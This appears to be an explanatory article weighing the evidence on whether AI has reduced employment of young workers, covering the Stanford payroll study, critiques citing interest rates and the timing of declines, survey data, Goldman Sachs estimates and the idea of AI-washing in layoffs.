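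Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly used AI to help them do the task, and workers over 40 tended to gain there. This distinction comes from Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things they learned on the job, such as which customer complaints are serious. The theory is plausible, but the evidence on textbook knowledge is weak, because its link to slow job growth for young people is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

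### Interest rates and timing

The most detailed critique comes from two Google economists, whose employer has an interest in showing that AI isn't destroying jobs. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released.

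They also doubt that companies could have replaced anyone so quickly. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline in young people's employment had happened by June 2023. By then, companies had been able to build ChatGPT into their own software for only three months, and OpenAI didn't release a version with the security that large employers expect until August.

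The Stanford researchers partly conceded this point in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a reply published in February. They wrote that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they control for changes at each company. Other factors were at least partly responsible for the earlier losses. The concession matters because the study's best-known charts show young workers' employment starting to fall right after ChatGPT's release.

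Their answer on interest rates is stronger. Using other economists' estimates of how much rising rates hurt each occupation, they found that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less exposed to interest rates. Construction, for example, is highly exposed to interest rates but very little to AI. But those estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may understate what happened to software companies in 2022. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall, which is better evidence.

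Iscenko and Curto Millet also showed how a hiring freeze can look as if employers are targeting young workers. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or laid off for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size because younger workers replace those who age out of it.

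This could explain much of the difference between age groups if hiring slowed most in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that companies cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than this explanation would predict. The researchers also found a similar gap among people aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. Still, neither side can easily say why hiring slowed, and the same gap between age groups would appear if companies stopped hiring because of AI.

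Using data up to August 2025, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior job postings had fallen roughly in parallel in the occupations most exposed to AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites more recent data from the job site Indeed showing that entry-level postings in the United States fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose 14.7%. Those figures cover all occupations, so they don't show whether the gap was wider in jobs where AI is most useful.

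### Technology, remote work and education

The slump in technology hiring explains little of the result for young workers. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers left out computer occupations, and it was only slightly smaller when they left out technology companies. The table shows the effect of accounting for other differences between occupations. It compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25.

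| What the researchers accounted for | Gap in employment growth by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 points |
| Share of job postings that offer remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Education is the only factor that makes a large difference, and that difference is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt them in any job that requires a degree. But if AI is best at what universities teach, accounting for degrees removes part of AI's effect. The two estimates, 18 and 9 points, are best read as a range.

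The role of remote work in junior hiring is more disputed than the table suggests. Lambert and Schindler, using professional profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for working from home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on payroll records, the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work mostly disappeared. Nobody has yet explained why the two data sources give different results.

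Critics also point out that measures of AI exposure differ. The Stanford team tried five other measures, and young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 10% to 13% under all of them, so the result is unlikely to come from one odd ranking. The agreement doesn't show that AI caused the decline, because these measures tend to rank office work high and manual work low, and anything else that hurt young office workers would also show up under each of them.

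### Trends from before ChatGPT

Young people in jobs exposed to AI did much better than others in 2020, when offices moved online and restaurants closed, but then lost that advantage. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the decline began too early for generative AI to have started it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the relative position of the most exposed young workers has fallen by about 30 percentage points since its peak in mid-2020. The first 13 points, lost by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 took these workers below their 2018 and 2019 position, so a return to normal after the pandemic doesn't explain that part of the decline.

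Dominski and Lee (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, an analysis since extended to mid-2026. They found no evidence that exposed occupations were already losing young workers before generative AI, and the largest declines were in the periods ending in 2026. They warn that starting a comparison during the pandemic can make the recovery of jobs in restaurants and shops look like a decline in office jobs.

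### Studies that find little or no effect

Government surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind those in the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the payroll data, but by only 2 in the American Community Survey, a difference that could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are nearly equal, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers pulling ahead. So the 19% figure probably overstates the gap for the whole country, but it may be about right for the white-collar industries where employers most often attribute layoffs to AI.

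Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI in the summer of 2026, when they thought it should be easiest to see because new graduates were looking for work and AI use had become widespread. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

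Both studies can be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a junior analyst may take a job managing a restaurant and so count as employed. In the ADP records, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. If both studies are right, AI has so far pushed some young people into different and perhaps worse jobs without leaving many of them unemployed.

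Evidence from abroad is also divided. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in exposed jobs had declined in Denmark too, but not because of AI. In Britain, companies with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a November paper, cites a Swedish study that found a decline, and concludes that how much AI reduces demand for junior workers is still unresolved.

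### Goldman's estimates

In April, Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI had reduced US job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, according to the bank's *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026). This net figure includes about 9,000 jobs a month that AI added in occupations where it makes people more productive, which implies that it removed about 25,000 a month in occupations where it can replace them, such as insurance claims clerks and bill collectors. Most of the loss fell on younger, less experienced workers.

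By June the net loss had fallen to about 11,000 jobs a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, attributes the improvement to data-center construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month, and not to a slowdown in replacement. If the 11,000 figure includes those construction jobs, the loss elsewhere was closer to 20,000 a month.

Goldman's figure of 11,000 is close only by coincidence to the roughly 13,000 cuts a month that employers attributed to AI in 2026, because it includes people companies never hired and subtracts jobs that AI created.

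Goldman's later notes suggest the effect is becoming easier to detect. In *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese report on the research, 赵 writes that in October, industries that used AI more had higher unemployment, but the link with slower job growth was not statistically significant. By December both links were significant outside manufacturing, Lichtenberg reports. Goldman saw the clearest losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Goldman's Sarah Dong, who wrote that AI's impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months."

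These comparisons between industries are less rigorous than the Stanford study because the heaviest users of AI include technology companies that overhired during the pandemic.

### What happens to people who lose exposed jobs

Young people may have the most trouble getting into jobs exposed to AI, but older workers who lose those jobs take longer to return to full-time work. Workers displaced from exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find new work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, according to research by Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over, and three weeks for younger people.

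Mei's result differs from the Yale team's finding that people from exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer. Mei looked only at people who had recently lost their jobs, so he could have picked up a change that would be hard to see in a broader group. However, he classed workers as "AI-exposed" by the job they had held, whatever the reason for the layoff. An office worker dismissed because of falling sales would also take longer to find work if other companies had stopped hiring office staff. Mei's one-year result also includes only people who lost their jobs by about October 2025, before most of the layoffs that companies attributed to AI.

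Goldman economists studied 25 occupations that technology had hit especially hard, including typists, travel agents and photo processors. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25% in five years. In 17 of them, the main cause was more people leaving or losing their jobs rather than less hiring. If AI follows that pattern, the hiring slowdown could be an early stage, with more layoffs to come. But these occupations were among the worst cases in decades of technological change, so that may never happen in most jobs exposed to AI.

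### How both sides can be partly right

A company can need fewer people because of AI and still give a false reason for a layoff. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each year 100 leave and it hires 100 graduates to replace them. This year AI does enough of the junior work that it hires only 60. Then the company loses its largest customer, lays off 80 experienced employees as a result, and tells investors that AI made the cuts possible.

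| | Jobs | Real cause | Cuts in Challenger's AI tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates not hired | 40 | AI | 0 |
| Employees laid off | 80 | Lost customer | 80 |

Critics would be right to call the layoff AI-washing, but AI would still be eliminating 40 other jobs at the company. The tally would record the wrong people, number and kind of cut. Proving that the layoff was unrelated to AI would not show that AI had no effect on the company.

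The Stanford results also suggest which claims deserve more suspicion. They point to fewer young recruits in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI, with little change for experienced staff. Klarna's hiring freeze fits this pattern fairly well. Amazon looks almost like the reverse, because it cut senior staff and then hired thousands of interns and graduates.

A hiring freeze doesn't prove that AI can do the work. Most organizations in the Return on AI Institute's survey had held back hiring in anticipation of AI, so some of the shortfall in young workers may result from forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Companies would then eventually have to hire again, and the shortfall would shrink. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks payroll figures as they come in, so a reversal should show up there long before it appears in the national statistics.
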